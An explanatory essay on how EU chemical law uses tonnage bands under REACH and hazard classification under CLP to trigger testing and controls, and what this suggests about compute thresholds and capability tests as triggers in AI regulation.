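# Tonnage bands and hazard classification in EU chemical law as a precedent for AI regulatory triggers

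## Hazard, exposure and the problem of deciding what to test

European Union law has two main ways of deciding which chemicals to regulate. The first is based on quantity, so the more of a substance a company makes or imports each year, the more safety data it has to produce. The second is based on the substance's hazards. Evidence that it causes cancer, for instance, can lead to duties and restrictions even if companies sell very little of it. Lawmakers who write rules for artificial intelligence can similarly tie duties to the amount of computation used to train a model, to the results of tests for dangerous abilities, or to both. The chemical rules have been in force for far longer, so they are worth studying as a precedent, though not necessarily worth copying.

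The chemical side of this comparison mainly concerns two EU regulations, REACH and CLP. REACH, Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006, covers the registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals. In *REACH Regulation*, the European Commission calls it the main EU law to protect health and the environment from chemical risks. A company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance in a year must register it and submit a dossier of safety data. CLP, Regulation (EC) No 1272/2008, covers classification, labelling and packaging. Companies must classify, label and package hazardous chemicals properly before putting them on the market, as the Swedish Chemicals Agency explains in *CLP*. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) runs both systems.

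### Hazard, exposure and risk

Household bleach is a solution of sodium hypochlorite, usually at about 5%. According to the UK Health Security Agency's *Sodium hypochlorite* (2025), accidentally swallowing a small amount usually does little more than burn the mouth and throat and cause thirst. Swallowing a large amount, or any amount of a more concentrated product, can cause life-threatening corrosive damage. Water suppliers use the same chemical to protect public supplies from cholera and typhoid, and people drink the treated water every day. Bleach in a sealed bottle on a high shelf is still corrosive, but it harms nobody because nobody is exposed to it.

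Hazard is the capacity to cause harm, such as the corrosive power of bleach, whether or not anyone comes into contact with it. Exposure is how much of a hazardous thing reaches people or the environment, for how long and by what route. Risk is the likelihood and severity of harm, and it depends on both hazard and exposure. The Swedish Chemicals Agency's *Hazard and risk assessment of chemicals* writes the relation as hazard × exposure = risk. This is a simplification, because in practice assessors compare measured or estimated exposure with what they know about toxicity, but it shows that without exposure there is no risk. Everyday speech blurs these words, and *Why a tiger is a hazard, but not necessarily a risk*, from the German risk-assessment institute BfR, adds that academic disciplines define them differently too. Its example is a tiger, which could maul a visitor but poses little risk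 from inside a zoo enclosure.

Exposure can also be harder for a regulator to study than hazard. Hazard belongs to the substance, so a good study done in one country holds in every other. Exposure, as the Swedish Chemicals Agency notes, depends on working conditions, waste handling and even climate, and someone has to find out who uses the substance and how. When EU member states assessed older chemicals in the 1990s, their officials often could not establish all the uses.

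### More substances than anyone can test

The European Commission's *Strategy for a future Chemicals Policy* (2001), the White Paper that led to REACH, shows the size of the task. Companies had reported 100,106 substances on the European market in 1981, and by 2001 the Commission estimated that some 30,000 of them were selling in volumes above a tonne. The standard first package of tests, the "base set", cost about €85,000 per substance, and the two levels of long-term testing cost about €250,000 and €325,000. Base sets for the whole 1981 list would have cost roughly €8.5 billion, excluding tests for slow effects such as cancer.

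The Commission instead budgeted €2.1 billion over eleven years for the 30,000 substances, an average of €70,000 each, which is less than the price of one base set. The cost was this low partly because the plan required only light testing, generally without animals, for the roughly 20,000 substances sold in volumes of 1–10 tonnes.

More money would not have solved the problem. Laboratories lacked good methods for testing some effects, notably hormone disruption, and many of the studies used live animals. The European Commission judged it "neither possible nor desirable" to test until every hazard was known. It also worried that substances with small sales would never earn enough to cover a large testing bill.

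A regulator can test the worst substances first only if it already knows which those are. Systematic testing of newer substances had found about 70% of them dangerous, under a legal definition that covered irritants as well as carcinogens. If older substances were similar, most of them were also hazardous to some degree, but nobody knew how severe the hazard was for most of them.

Molecular structure gives only a weak clue about which substances to test. *A framework for chemical safety assessment incorporating new approach methodologies within REACH* (Ball, Bars and colleagues, 2022) describes a screening method that sorts chemicals into classes and treats each one as if it were as potent as the worst in its class. Potency within a class can vary by seven orders of magnitude, so the method may overstate a chemical's potency by a factor of ten million. This is a cautious way to set a safe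 dose, but it gives little help in picking out the few substances that deserve an expensive study. Ball and colleagues, several of whom work for chemical companies, think that computer models and cell tests can narrow the uncertainty step by step. But cell tests also cost money, and a regulator still has to decide which substances to test this way and who should run the tests.

So the rule has to start from something known before any test. A trigger is a condition that, once met, brings a legal duty or control into force. Some triggers are also proxies, which are easy to measure and stand in for what the rule-maker cares about. Yearly tonnage is one, and a company can read it off its production and import records.

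*Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2006), the text of REACH, gives two reasons for using tonnage as a trigger. The first is that volume indicates how far people and the environment might be exposed. The second is that companies should have to assess a substance only above a certain volume, so that they can afford the work. The second reason is about money rather than danger, so a tonnage trigger is partly a measure of ability to pay, and some of its features make sense only when it is understood that way.

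Opinions differ on how well tonnage indicates exposure. The Swedish Chemicals Agency accepts volume, together with information on how people use a substance, as a basis for a first estimate when detailed data are missing. Ball and colleagues agree that tonnage can stand in for the dose and the number of people exposed, but call it a poor surrogate. Tonnage does not indicate hazard at all, because a thousand tonnes of a harmless substance falls into the same band as a thousand tonnes of a carcinogen.

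### Why the EU adopted REACH

Before REACH, the duty to test a chemical depended on when it reached the market. A substance that arrived after September 1981 counted as new, and its maker had to test it before selling more than 10 kg, with further tests at thresholds from 100 kg to 1,000 tonnes. By 2001 there were about 2,700 new substances. Older substances, which made up more than 99% of the volume on the market, were exempt.

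Authorities could demand tests on an older substance only after proving that it might present a serious risk, which the European Commission observed was almost impossible without test results. Authorities had selected about 140 of the older substances for full risk assessment and had finished only a small number. The Commission cited asbestos, benzene and DDT as examples of the damage that ignorance can cause. Their harms became known only after large-scale use, so controls came after the damage.

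The split also encouraged companies to keep using the substances about which least was known. Ten Brink, Monkhouse and colleagues (2003) pointed out in *Ad hoc Report on Chemicals*, a briefing for the European Parliament, that the cost of introducing a new substance gave companies a reason to stay with existing ones.

REACH put old and new substances under one set of rules, with deadlines for the old ones. For new substances, the entry threshold rose from 10 kg to one tonne. Volume-based testing already applied to new chemicals, where the Commission thought it had worked well, and REACH extended it to the rest of the market. The biggest change was in who had to do the work. As ten Brink and colleagues put it, authorities previously had to prove a chemical unsafe before restricting it, while under the proposal industry would have to show that people could use it safely. In the adopted law,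 this shift is most complete for data, but public authorities still have to build the case for a restriction.

Rudén and Hansson (2009), in *Registration, Evaluation, and Authorization of Chemicals (REACH) Is but the First Step*, name the lack of hazard data on the vast majority of industrial chemicals as a major justification for REACH. How much of that gap to close was negotiated. Ten Brink and colleagues report estimates that the 2003 consultation draft would have cost industry about €12.6 billion over eleven years. The formal proposal that October cut this to around €2.3 billion, including fees, mainly by requiring fewer safety reports, though lighter demands on the 1–10 tonne band also saved €0.6 billion. In their briefing, they conclude that the proposal was considerably less ambitious environmentally but still a major step forward.

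The Parliament and Council adopted REACH in December 2006, it entered into force in June 2007, and the last registration deadline for older substances fell in May 2018. ECHA's database now covers nearly 500,000 chemicals and holds REACH registration data for more than 25,000 of them, according to Press Club Brussels' *Council and Parliament strike deal for a stronger European Chemicals Agency*. The basic design looks set to last for some years. According to the Council of the EU's *REACH Regulation* (2026), the Commission dropped a promised legislative revision for its current term in April 2026 and intends to adapt the rules through committee procedures instead.

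### Information triggers and control triggers

A regulatory trigger can impose two kinds of requirement. An information trigger makes a company run tests or gather records, and usually give the results to an authority. A control trigger limits what people may do with something or dictates how they must handle it, for example by banning a use or requiring a warning label.

Under REACH, tonnage triggers registration, which requires companies to generate data on a substance, assess its risks and send a dossier to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). ECHA and the member states can then check the dossier and ask for more. What they learn may lead to one of two control procedures. Under authorisation, companies need the Commission's permission to use a "substance of very high concern", which is one that officials have identified as having one of the most serious hazards. Under restriction, the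 EU can ban or limit any substance whose risks need action. Tonnage alone does not put a substance under either procedure.

Nobody may make or import more than a tonne a year of an unregistered substance in the EU. To register a substance, a company must supply the required file, but the file doesn't have to show that the substance is safe. A company that reports that its substance causes cancer has still met the registration duty. The control rules then determine what happens to the substance.

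CLP sits between the two. REACH specifies which data companies must provide, as Rudén and Hansson explain, and classification law supplies the criteria for judging those data. A classification then triggers further duties under CLP and, as the Swedish Chemicals Agency warns companies, under other EU laws. Labelling counts as a control here because it communicates a finding and requires no new test.

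An information trigger that catches a harmless substance wastes the company's money and perhaps laboratory animals, whereas a control trigger that does so may remove a useful product from the market or make everyone who handles it take needless precautions. This is a reason to accept a rough proxy for information triggers but to want evidence of actual hazard for control triggers. Yet control triggers rely on information triggers. ChemSec's *Hazard and risk in EU chemicals legislation* (2025), a paper from a campaign group that wants hazard at the centre of the law, rests on the point that risk management can begin only after someone knows a chemical's hazardous properties. A dangerous substance that stays below the information trigger may therefore never reach the control trigger.

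### The same problem for AI models

AI developers and regulators face a similar difficulty. Above all, they need to know whether a new model can do serious harm, for example by giving real help to someone building a biological weapon. They find out by running a dangerous-capability test, which checks whether a model can do a specified harmful thing, but they need a model to test. Developers can examine unfinished versions and extrapolate from smaller models, much as toxicologists extrapolate from molecular structure, but such a forecast can miss an ability that emerges late or that nobody thought to look for.

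Training compute is available much sooner. It is the total number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that go into training a model. For a standard language model, engineers use a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. A developer who plans to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens can estimate before training starts that the run will use about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Later rounds of training add to the total.

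A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which an AI rule applies. Like a tonnage band, it is a trigger based on a proxy. Tonnage is a rough guide to exposure, whereas compute is a rough guide to what a model can do, which is a matter of hazard.

Lawmakers can use a compute threshold as an information trigger, which requires developers who cross it to test the model and report the results, or as a control trigger, which requires them to hold back the model's release whatever the tests show. A test result can also trigger controls. For example, lawmakers could require safeguards for any model that gives real help with a biological weapon, however little compute went into it. But in practice that rule would reach only models that had been tested, so someone would first have to decide which models to test.

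## How tonnage bands set the duty to produce data

REACH sets a threshold for registration at one tonne a year and three higher thresholds at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year. A company has to supply more data at each higher threshold. All four were still in the consolidated text of September 2025.

Suppose a company develops a new paint additive and makes 0.8 tonnes of it in the first year at a plant in the EU. CLP applies from the start, because the duty to classify has no minimum volume, but the company does not have to register the additive or run any of the tests on REACH's lists. The next year it plans to make 8 tonnes, so it has to register before that year's output reaches 1 tonne.

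### Whose tonnes count

Each company counts only its own tonnes, normally over a calendar year. If ten importers each bring 0.9 tonnes of a substance into the EU, none of them has to register, whereas a single importer of the same 9 tonnes would have to register and supply the data for the lowest band. Two subsidiaries of one group also count separately, because the regulation defines manufacturers and importers as legal persons. The regulation also includes a three-year average for older substances, and ECHA's *Guidance on registration* (2021) clarifies the counting rules for the period after the last deadline for those substances.

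Companies that register the same substance normally submit most of their data together, through a lead registrant that files the studies for the group. Each of the others needs only the studies that its own tonnage band requires, and pays a share of the cost of only those studies. A newcomer may not repeat an animal study that an earlier registrant has submitted, and must ask for access to it.

The standard data required for a substance therefore depend on the tonnage of its largest single registrant, not on total sales. A company that makes 120 tonnes has to propose a 90-day animal study, but ten companies that make 90 tonnes each do not, even though they make 900 tonnes between them. Combined tonnage matters only later, when ECHA and the member states use it, along with hazard and exposure, to choose substances for closer evaluation. The member state that evaluates a substance can seek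 studies that are not on the standard lists.

### The tests in each band

To register its 8 tonnes, the paint company sends ECHA a dossier that identifies the additive, describes its uses, classifies it, explains how to handle it safely and summarises the studies. The company must include all the relevant information it has, so the test lists are a minimum. If it had a cancer study, it would have to report the results even at this volume.

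ECHA then has three weeks to check that the dossier contains every required item. It does not assess the quality of the data at this stage. If the company hears nothing to the contrary within the three weeks, it can start production.

REACH lists the required tests in four annexes. Annex VII applies from one tonne, Annex VIII from 10, Annex IX from 100 and Annex X from 1,000. The requirements are cumulative, so a company in the top band has to meet those in all four. Annex VII also includes basic physical and chemical properties, which are the only data companies must provide for some older low-volume substances.

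The table below lists the main health and environmental tests. The health tests follow *Analysis of health concerns not addressed by REACH for low tonnage chemicals* (Botham, Cronin and colleagues, 2023), whose authors work at chemical companies, universities and the UK Health Security Agency.

| Starts at | Test | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 tonne | Skin and eye tests without live animals | Irritation and corrosive damage |
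| 1 tonne | Skin sensitisation test | Potential to cause allergic dermatitis |
| 1 tonne | Gene mutation test in bacteria | Damage to genetic material, a warning sign for cancer |
| 1 tonne | Single oral dose in animals | Lethal doses, but few effects short of death |
| 1 tonne | Short-term tests on water fleas and algae | Rapid harm to small aquatic life |
| 1 tonne | Ready biodegradability test | Whether microbes break the substance down quickly |
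| 10 tonnes | Mutation and chromosome tests in mammalian cells | Genetic damage that the bacterial test can miss |
| 10 tonnes | 28-day repeated-dose study in animals | Organ damage from several weeks of exposure |
| 10 tonnes | Reproductive and developmental screening, preferably in rats | Signs of harm to fertility or offspring |
| 10 tonnes | Short-term fish test | Concentrations that kill fish within days |
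| 10 tonnes | Sewage sludge, hydrolysis and adsorption tests | Harm to sewage treatment, breakdown in water, binding to soil |
| 100 tonnes | 90-day repeated-dose study in animals | Effects of months of exposure, and the dose at which they begin |
| 100 tonnes | Prenatal developmental study in one species | Malformations and other harm before birth |
| 100 tonnes | Extended one-generation reproductive study, if earlier results raise concern | Effects on fertility and on offspring as they mature |
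| 100 tonnes | Long-term tests on water fleas and fish | Harm to growth or reproduction at low concentrations |
| 100 tonnes | Further degradation and bioaccumulation studies | Persistence in water or soil, and build-up in living things |
| 1,000 tonnes | Extended one-generation study as a standard requirement | The same reproductive effects, without waiting for a warning sign |
| 1,000 tonnes | Developmental study in a second species | Harm that the first species did not show |
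| 1,000 tonnes | Study of 12 months or more, and a cancer study, if other evidence calls for them | Slow damage and tumours |
| 1,000 tonnes | Long-term tests on soil and sediment organisms | Lasting harm where the substance settles |

At 8 tonnes, the company will find out whether its additive burns the skin, causes allergies or mutates bacteria, but it will learn very little about how the additive affects a painter who breathes it every working day for years. The single-dose study mainly measures deaths, and Botham and colleagues think it is unlikely to detect most milder effects. In their view, the lowest band seems to rest on the assumption that low-volume chemicals need assessment only for short-term exposure.

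The 28-day study and the reproductive screening, required from 10 tonnes, give some evidence on longer exposure. They can reveal harm but often cannot show that a substance is safe. Botham and colleagues note that these studies may give a first sign of hormonal effects but cannot satisfy a regulator that there are none. Even above 1,000 tonnes, a company does not automatically have to run a cancer study.

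A worrying result can also bring a later test forward. Under *Commission Regulation (EU) 2022/477* (2022), which has applied since October 2022, a company in the lowest band whose substance gives a worrying result in the bacterial test must also test it on mammalian cells. If the substance remains a concern, the company may have to propose an animal study. The European Commission and ECHA had concluded in 2019 that several of the data requirements needed clearer wording.

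### The chemical safety report

In the third year, the paint company makes 12 tonnes. When it reaches 10 tonnes, it must immediately tell ECHA what additional information it needs, and ECHA puts it in touch with any earlier registrants who have the relevant studies. If nobody has them, the company commissions the Annex VIII tests itself, without needing permission first.

The company also has to write a chemical safety report, which the European Parliament and Council of the EU require from 10 tonnes per registrant. In the report, it assesses health hazards, physical hazards such as explosion, and environmental hazards. It also checks whether the additive is persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic (PBT), or very persistent and very bioaccumulative (vPvB). If the additive has certain hazards, the company must also estimate exposure.

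One aim of the health assessment is to find a dose that should be safe for people. In simplified form:

safe dose = highest dose that caused no harm in the study ÷ safety factors

The safety factors allow for differences between animals and humans, differences among people, and gaps in the data. Suppose rats showed no harm at 60 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, and the factors multiply to 300. The safe dose is then 0.2 milligrams per kilogram a day. If a longer study found the same harmless dose and justified a combined factor of 100, the safe dose would rise to 0.6 milligrams. Botham and colleagues point out that a 28-day study calls for additional safety factors. A company with less data therefore has to work with a stricter limit.

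The company must also adopt measures that adequately control the risks identified in the report and, where suitable, recommend them to customers in its safety data sheets. The 10-tonne threshold therefore requires some risk control as well as more information, but the company is the first to judge what is adequate.

### Permission for the larger studies

By the time output reaches 120 tonnes, the company needs the information in Annex IX. Before ordering the 90-day study, it must send ECHA a testing proposal and a timetable. This step applies to Annex IX and X studies because the European Parliament and Council of the EU allow tests on vertebrate animals only as a last resort.

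If the proposal involves testing on vertebrates, ECHA publishes the name of the substance and the effect to be tested for, and anyone with relevant scientific data has 45 days to submit it. ECHA can then approve the test, change its conditions, require further tests or reject the proposal. For a new substance such as the paint additive, ECHA must prepare a draft decision within 180 days of receiving the proposal, and the draft goes through a further procedure before it becomes final. If several registrants propose the same test, they have 90 days to agree on who will run it; otherwise, ECHA picks one of them.

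At 1,200 tonnes, the company would repeat this process for Annex X. It would propose, among other things, a developmental study in a second species and long-term tests on soil and sediment organisms. It would also need an extended one-generation study, unless it already had one from the previous band.

This procedure can spare animals, but it also delays the data. A dossier with a testing proposal counts as complete, so the company can sell 120 or even 1,200 tonnes a year before anyone has carried out the studies required at that volume. The delay affects the most informative tests and the most widely sold substances.

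### Omitting or replacing a test

Companies don't have to run every test on the list. Column 1 of each annex lists the standard information, and column 2 gives the conditions under which a company can omit, replace or delay it. For instance, a company can skip the short-term fish test if its substance is so insoluble that it is unlikely to harm fish. It can skip the reproductive screening if the substance is already known to cause cancer by damaging genes and the company has suitable safety measures in place. Another study would then use more animals and probably change little.

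Column 2 can also add requirements. A company must propose the 90-day study at 10 tonnes instead of 100 if people's exposure to the substance is frequent or prolonged enough to warrant a longer study and other data suggest a danger that a 28-day study would not detect.

Annex XI gives general grounds for avoiding a test, which companies can use for many different effects:

- Read-across uses results from a similar substance. If a close chemical relative of the paint additive has already been through a 90-day study, the company may be able to rely on that study, provided it can explain why the difference in structure does not matter.
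- Computer prediction estimates a property from the structure of the molecule, using patterns found in substances that scientists have already tested.
- Weight of evidence combines several sources, such as older studies, cell tests and human data, that would not be sufficient on their own.

A company may also omit the repeated-dose and reproductive studies in Annex VIII, and tests in Annexes IX and X, if its information on exposure and safety measures justifies this. Tonnage is a proxy for how many people may come into contact with the substance, and the company in effect replaces that proxy with evidence that few people do.

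All these routes depend on the company's own reasoning, which the completeness check does not assess. ECHA examines that reasoning only if it selects the dossier for a compliance check. EU law originally required far fewer of these checks, but ECHA must now select at least 20% of the dossiers in the tonnage bands above 100 tonnes and at least 20% of those in the bands below. The deadline for selecting the first group was the end of 2023, and the deadline for the second is the end of 2027. A weak argument for skipping a test may therefore go unchallenged for years.

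Botham and colleagues object to fixed test lists for a different reason, which is that a list may be out of date as soon as it appears. They want the law to name the health concern, such as cancer or harm to the unborn child, and leave the choice of methods to guidance that officials can update as the science improves. However, a named test is easier to enforce. An official can see at once whether a 90-day study is missing, but deciding whether a mixture of cell tests and computer models has dealt with a concern takes expert judgement. Botham and colleagues acknowledge that newer methods are still poorly suited to broad questions, such as what effects months of exposure might have.

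### Exempt and lightly regulated substances

The normal bands don't apply to some substances, however much of them companies make. Polymers, the long-chain molecules that make up plastics, are the largest group. The European Parliament and Council of the EU exempted them from registration and evaluation. Companies that make or import a polymer must instead register its monomers, the small molecules it is built from. This duty applies to each monomer that makes up at least 2% of the polymer's weight and totals a tonne or more a year, unless someone further up the supply chain has already registered it.

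Intermediates are substances that a factory makes only to turn into something else. An intermediate that never leaves the reaction equipment is outside REACH. If workers remove it and store it or move it to another site, the company must register it from one tonne. The company can usually submit just the data it already has if it keeps the substance rigorously contained throughout its life. Otherwise, it must supply a full dossier. Above 1,000 tonnes, an intermediate moved between sites also needs the Annex VII data. If the paint additive were such an intermediate, the company could make 1,200 tonnes of it with only the tests for the lowest band.

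Laboratory research under controlled conditions on less than a tonne of a substance a year falls below the registration threshold. A company that is testing a production process or trying out uses for a product can handle larger amounts for five years without registering. It has to notify ECHA, state the estimated quantity and list the customers involved. ECHA can require that only trained staff at those firms handle the substance, and only in controlled conditions. The quantity has no fixed limit in tonnes, but it must be no more than the research needs. ECHA can extend the exemption by up to five years, or by up to ten for substances used only to develop medicines or never placed on the market.

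Substances are also exempt to the extent that companies use them in medicines or food, which have their own laws. Many active ingredients in pesticides count as already registered. Another list exempts substances that officials consider to pose minimal risk because of their known properties.

The lighter rules for intermediates fit the idea that volume is a proxy for exposure, because a sealed process weakens the link between the two. The polymer exemption is harder to explain that way, since people handle plastics every day.

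### Why lawmakers chose volume

The reasons that REACH itself gives for using tonnage are exposure and cost. On exposure, Botham and colleagues call tonnage a "pragmatic but clearly imperfect surrogate", because it leaves out how people use a substance and how it behaves physically. A rough calculation shows how much this can matter:

amount released = yearly volume × share that escapes

If a well-sealed plant uses 1,000 tonnes of an intermediate and 0.001% escapes, the release is 10 kilograms. If painters spray 0.8 tonnes of an additive and 10% of it ends up in the air, the release is 80 kilograms. With these invented percentages, the additive causes eight times the release but stays below the registration threshold. Volume is a better guide to releases when companies use substances in similar ways.

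The cost argument is simpler. At the prices in the Commission's 2001 White Paper, the basic tests and both levels of long-term testing cost about €660,000 per substance. That is €660 per kilogram of annual output for a company that sells one tonne a year, and 66 cents per kilogram for one that sells 1,000 tonnes. Companies can share the cost and spread it over several years, but a full set of tests could still keep many low-volume products off the market.

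Testing in stages also suits the way toxicologists work. Botham and colleagues note that researchers use the results of one study to choose the doses for the next, and that later studies are more complex and expensive. A company that moves up through the bands therefore runs the studies in roughly the order a laboratory would choose. But this explains only the order of the tests, because a company under REACH often goes on to the next study because it has sold more, whereas a laboratory could do so because the last study gave a worrying result.

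Volume is also fairly easy to verify. An inspector can compare a company's declared tonnage with its production records, invoices and customs papers without settling a scientific dispute about toxicity. The company can anticipate a threshold and budget for the tests before it expands production. The total for a whole market is harder to verify because it requires adding up competitors' sales. Under REACH, registrants must not exchange production, import or sales volumes when they share test data. Counting each company separately avoids that problem, but it lets a widely sold substance stay in a low band when many small suppliers divide the market.

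## How hazard classification triggers controls at any volume

At 0.8 tonnes a year, the paint company did not have to send ECHA a dossier, but CLP still required it to work out whether its additive was hazardous before selling any paint. CLP has only a few exemptions, such as those for finished medicines, cosmetics, food, and laboratory substances that never reach the market.

The approach is older than REACH. The EU's first law on classifying dangerous substances dates from 1967, and CLP replaced it in stages. *Classification labelling and packaging of chemical substances and mixtures* (2022), by the environmental policy institute IEEP, describes the core of this legislation as EU-wide criteria that companies must apply to decide whether a substance or mixture could damage health or the environment.

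### Classes, categories and evidence

A hazard class is a type of harm, such as flammability, cancer or damage to aquatic life. Most classes have two or more categories, each with its own evidence requirements. The table gives examples from Annex I to CLP.

| Hazard class | Category | Evidence needed | Statement on the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flammable liquids | 2 | Flash point below 23 °C and boiling point above 35 °C | Highly flammable liquid and vapour |
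| Acute toxicity, swallowed | 3 | A dose of 50–300 mg per kg of body weight kills half the test animals | Toxic if swallowed |
| Carcinogenicity | 1A | Mainly studies of people | May cause cancer |
| Carcinogenicity | 1B | Mainly studies of animals | May cause cancer |
| Carcinogenicity | 2 | Some evidence, but not enough for category 1 | Suspected of causing cancer |

A lower category number means a more potent poison in the acute toxicity class, but stronger evidence in the cancer class. A weak carcinogen with good human studies therefore goes into category 1A, while a potent one with a single doubtful animal study may go into category 2. Animal evidence is normally strong enough for category 1B if a substance causes tumours in two species, or in two independent studies of one species. One well-run study that finds tumours in both sexes can also be enough.

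CLP does not require companies to run new tests for health or environmental hazards. They must collect the available information, check that it is reliable and compare it with the classification criteria. They do have to test for physical hazards, such as flammability, if they lack reliable data. A substance may therefore be unclassified because scientists tested it and found it harmless, or because nobody has tested it.

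Mixtures have concentration limits. If the additive is a category 1B carcinogen, any paint that contains at least 0.1% of it normally counts as carcinogenic too. For a category 2 carcinogen, the limit is 1%. A paint with 0.5% of the additive would need a cancer warning in the first case but not in the second. These limits apply to each tin, regardless of how many the company sells.

### Labels and notification

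Once the company has classified its additive as hazardous, it must label the additive. For a category 1B carcinogen, the label needs a health-hazard pictogram, the word "Danger", a statement of the cancer hazard, and advice on precautions. Labels for category 2 carcinogens use the milder word "Warning". The company must also give professional customers a safety data sheet that explains the hazards and how to handle the product.

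The company must notify ECHA of the classification within a month of first placing a hazardous substance on the market, again with no minimum tonnage. If it has already registered the substance, the dossier takes the place of the notification. The notification covers every hazard class. Where the company has left a class blank, it must state whether data were missing, inconclusive, or good enough to show that the substance did not meet the criteria. ECHA publishes much of this in an inventory, so officials can learn about substances that they would never see through registration. But a notification contains a company's conclusions and no studies, so it is much less informative than a dossier.

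### Company classification and harmonised classification

Two companies can classify the same substance differently from the same studies. CLP requires them to make every effort to agree, but not to reach agreement. For the most serious hazards, the EU therefore sets a single harmonised classification by law, in Annex VI to CLP.

Great Britain's version of the regulation still has the original list of those hazards. *Establishing mandatory classification of substances* lists substances that cause respiratory allergies and those that are carcinogenic, mutagenic or toxic to reproduction (CMR). Active ingredients in pesticides and biocides also normally receive an official classification. The EU has since added the hazard classes it created in 2023 to its own list. For other hazards, officials can propose a harmonised classification if they justify the need for EU-wide action.

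A national authority or a company sends a classification proposal to ECHA, which invites comments. ECHA's Committee for Risk Assessment, a group of scientific experts, then gives an opinion on whether the evidence meets the criteria, and the Commission turns the result into law. The Norwegian Environment Agency's *Høring* (2026) explains that an adopted classification binds everyone in the European Economic Area who has to classify the substance. Substances with proposals open for comment in November 2026 included 6PPD, which protects tyre rubber from cracking, and an extract of grapevine wood.

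The Norwegian agency describes classification as resting on a substance's intrinsic properties. The experts in this procedure never consider how much of the substance companies sell or how many people touch it. Volume and exposure may affect which substances officials choose to work on, but not whether a substance meets the criteria.

A harmonised entry covers only the hazard classes named in it. If the EU has classified a company's paint additive as a carcinogen, the company must label it as one, but it still has to assess for itself whether the additive is flammable or harms fish.

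### The hazard classes added in 2023

CLP follows a United Nations system for classifying chemicals, which the EU adopts in stages. *EU CLP Update* (Moseley, 2026) reports that the Commission has proposed aligning CLP with more recent revisions of the system. In 2023, the EU added its own hazard classes to those in the UN system through Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/707.

To classify a substance as an endocrine disruptor, an assessor needs evidence that it acts on the hormone system, evidence that it causes harm, and a biologically plausible link between the two. CLP has separate classes for effects on people and on wildlife, each with a category 1 for known or presumed disruptors and a category 2 for suspected ones.

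The other new classes cover substances that remain in the environment for a long time. PBT and vPvB substances also build up in living things. Substances that are persistent, mobile and toxic (PMT), or very persistent and very mobile (vPvM), travel with water instead of sticking to soil, so they can reach groundwater and are hard to remove from drinking water. Mobility is measured by how strongly a substance binds to the organic carbon in soil. A substance counts as very mobile if, at equilibrium, its concentration in that carbon (per kilogram) is less than 100 times its concentration in the surrounding water (per litre).

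Companies had to apply the new classes to new substances from May 2025 and to substances already on the market by November 2026. They have until May 2028 to apply them to mixtures on sale before May 2026. Regulators had already identified some endocrine disruptors, PBTs and vPvBs under REACH and the pesticide and biocide laws, and the Commission wants to add these to Annex VI without assessing them again. It was taking comments on that proposal until 24 November 2026, according to the Norwegian Environment Agency's *Oppdatering av CLP-forordningen* (2026).

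### A worked example: is the additive vPvB?

The vPvB class depends on two measurements. One is the half-life, the time it takes for half of a substance to break down in water, sediment or soil. The other is the bioconcentration factor, which researchers usually measure by keeping fish in water that contains a little of the substance:

bioconcentration factor = concentration in the fish (mg per kg) ÷ concentration in the water (mg per litre)

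Annex I to CLP uses the same cut-offs as Annex XIII to REACH:

| Measurement | PBT | vPvB |
|---|---|---|
| Half-life in sea water | Over 60 days | Over 60 days |
| Half-life in fresh or estuarine water | Over 40 days | Over 60 days |
| Half-life in marine sediment | Over 180 days | Over 180 days |
| Half-life in fresh or estuarine sediment | Over 120 days | Over 180 days |
| Half-life in soil | Over 120 days | Over 180 days |
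| Bioconcentration factor | Over 2,000 | Over 5,000 |
| Evidence of toxicity | Required | Not required |

Suppose the paint additive has a half-life of 45 days in river water, 200 days in river sediment and 150 days in soil. It is very persistent because its half-life in sediment is over the 180-day limit, and exceeding one limit is enough. In the fish test, the water contains 0.001 mg per litre and the fish end up with 6.2 mg per kilogram. The bioconcentration factor is 6.2 ÷ 0.001 = 6,200, which is over 5,000, so the additive is also very bioaccumulative. The company has to classify it as vPvB.

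If the fish had contained 3.4 mg per kilogram, the factor would have been 3,400. The additive would no longer be vPvB, but it would still be persistent and bioaccumulative by the PBT limits, so whether it was PBT would depend on its toxicity. It would count as toxic if, for instance, long-term exposure harmed aquatic life at less than 0.01 mg per litre, or if it was a category 1 carcinogen.

Deciding whether a substance meets the numerical cut-offs takes judgement. Substances break down more slowly in the cold, and ECHA's guidance uses 12 °C as the reference temperature. Under the guidance's standard conversion, a half-life of 90 days measured in soil at 20 °C becomes about 190 days at 12 °C, which moves the substance from well below the vPvB limit to just above it. Assessors also have to weigh conflicting studies, and some substances are so insoluble that a fish test in water provides little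 useful information.

A substance can meet the definition of very persistent and very bioaccumulative (vPvB) without any evidence that it is toxic. If a substance has a half-life of 180 days in soil, about a quarter of it remains after a year, and each new release adds to what is left. It could prove harmful after decades of use, when nobody can remove it from the environment, and the law treats that possibility as a hazard in itself.

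At 0.8 tonnes a year, however, the company would probably not have these half-life and fish studies, because REACH does not normally require them below 100 tonnes.

### From classification to the Candidate List

Classification alone brings labels, data sheets and notification. The stronger controls in REACH start with Article 57, which defines the properties that can make something a substance of very high concern (SVHC):

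- It meets the criteria for category 1A or 1B as a carcinogen, a mutagen or a substance toxic to reproduction.
- It is PBT or vPvB.
- Scientific evidence shows probable serious effects that give rise to an equivalent level of concern, as officials decide case by case.

The last of these is the most open-ended. It lets officials act on endocrine disruptors, which Article 57 names as an example, and on hazards the article does not list, such as mobility. In 2019, ECHA listed HFPO-DA, a chemical used to make fluoropolymers, partly because it persists and spreads in water. CLP now has classes for such substances, but Article 57 does not mention them, so officials still have to argue each case.

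A member state, or ECHA at the Commission's request, can propose a substance as an SVHC by submitting a file on its properties. Interested parties then have 45 days to comment. If they object or add information, a committee of member-state representatives considers the case, and a unanimous vote puts the substance on the Candidate List. If the committee is divided, the Commission decides. DEHP, a plasticiser that makes PVC flexible, joined the list in the first batch, in October 2008. It already had a harmonised classification as toxic to reproduction, equivalent to today's category 1B, so its hazard was not in dispute.

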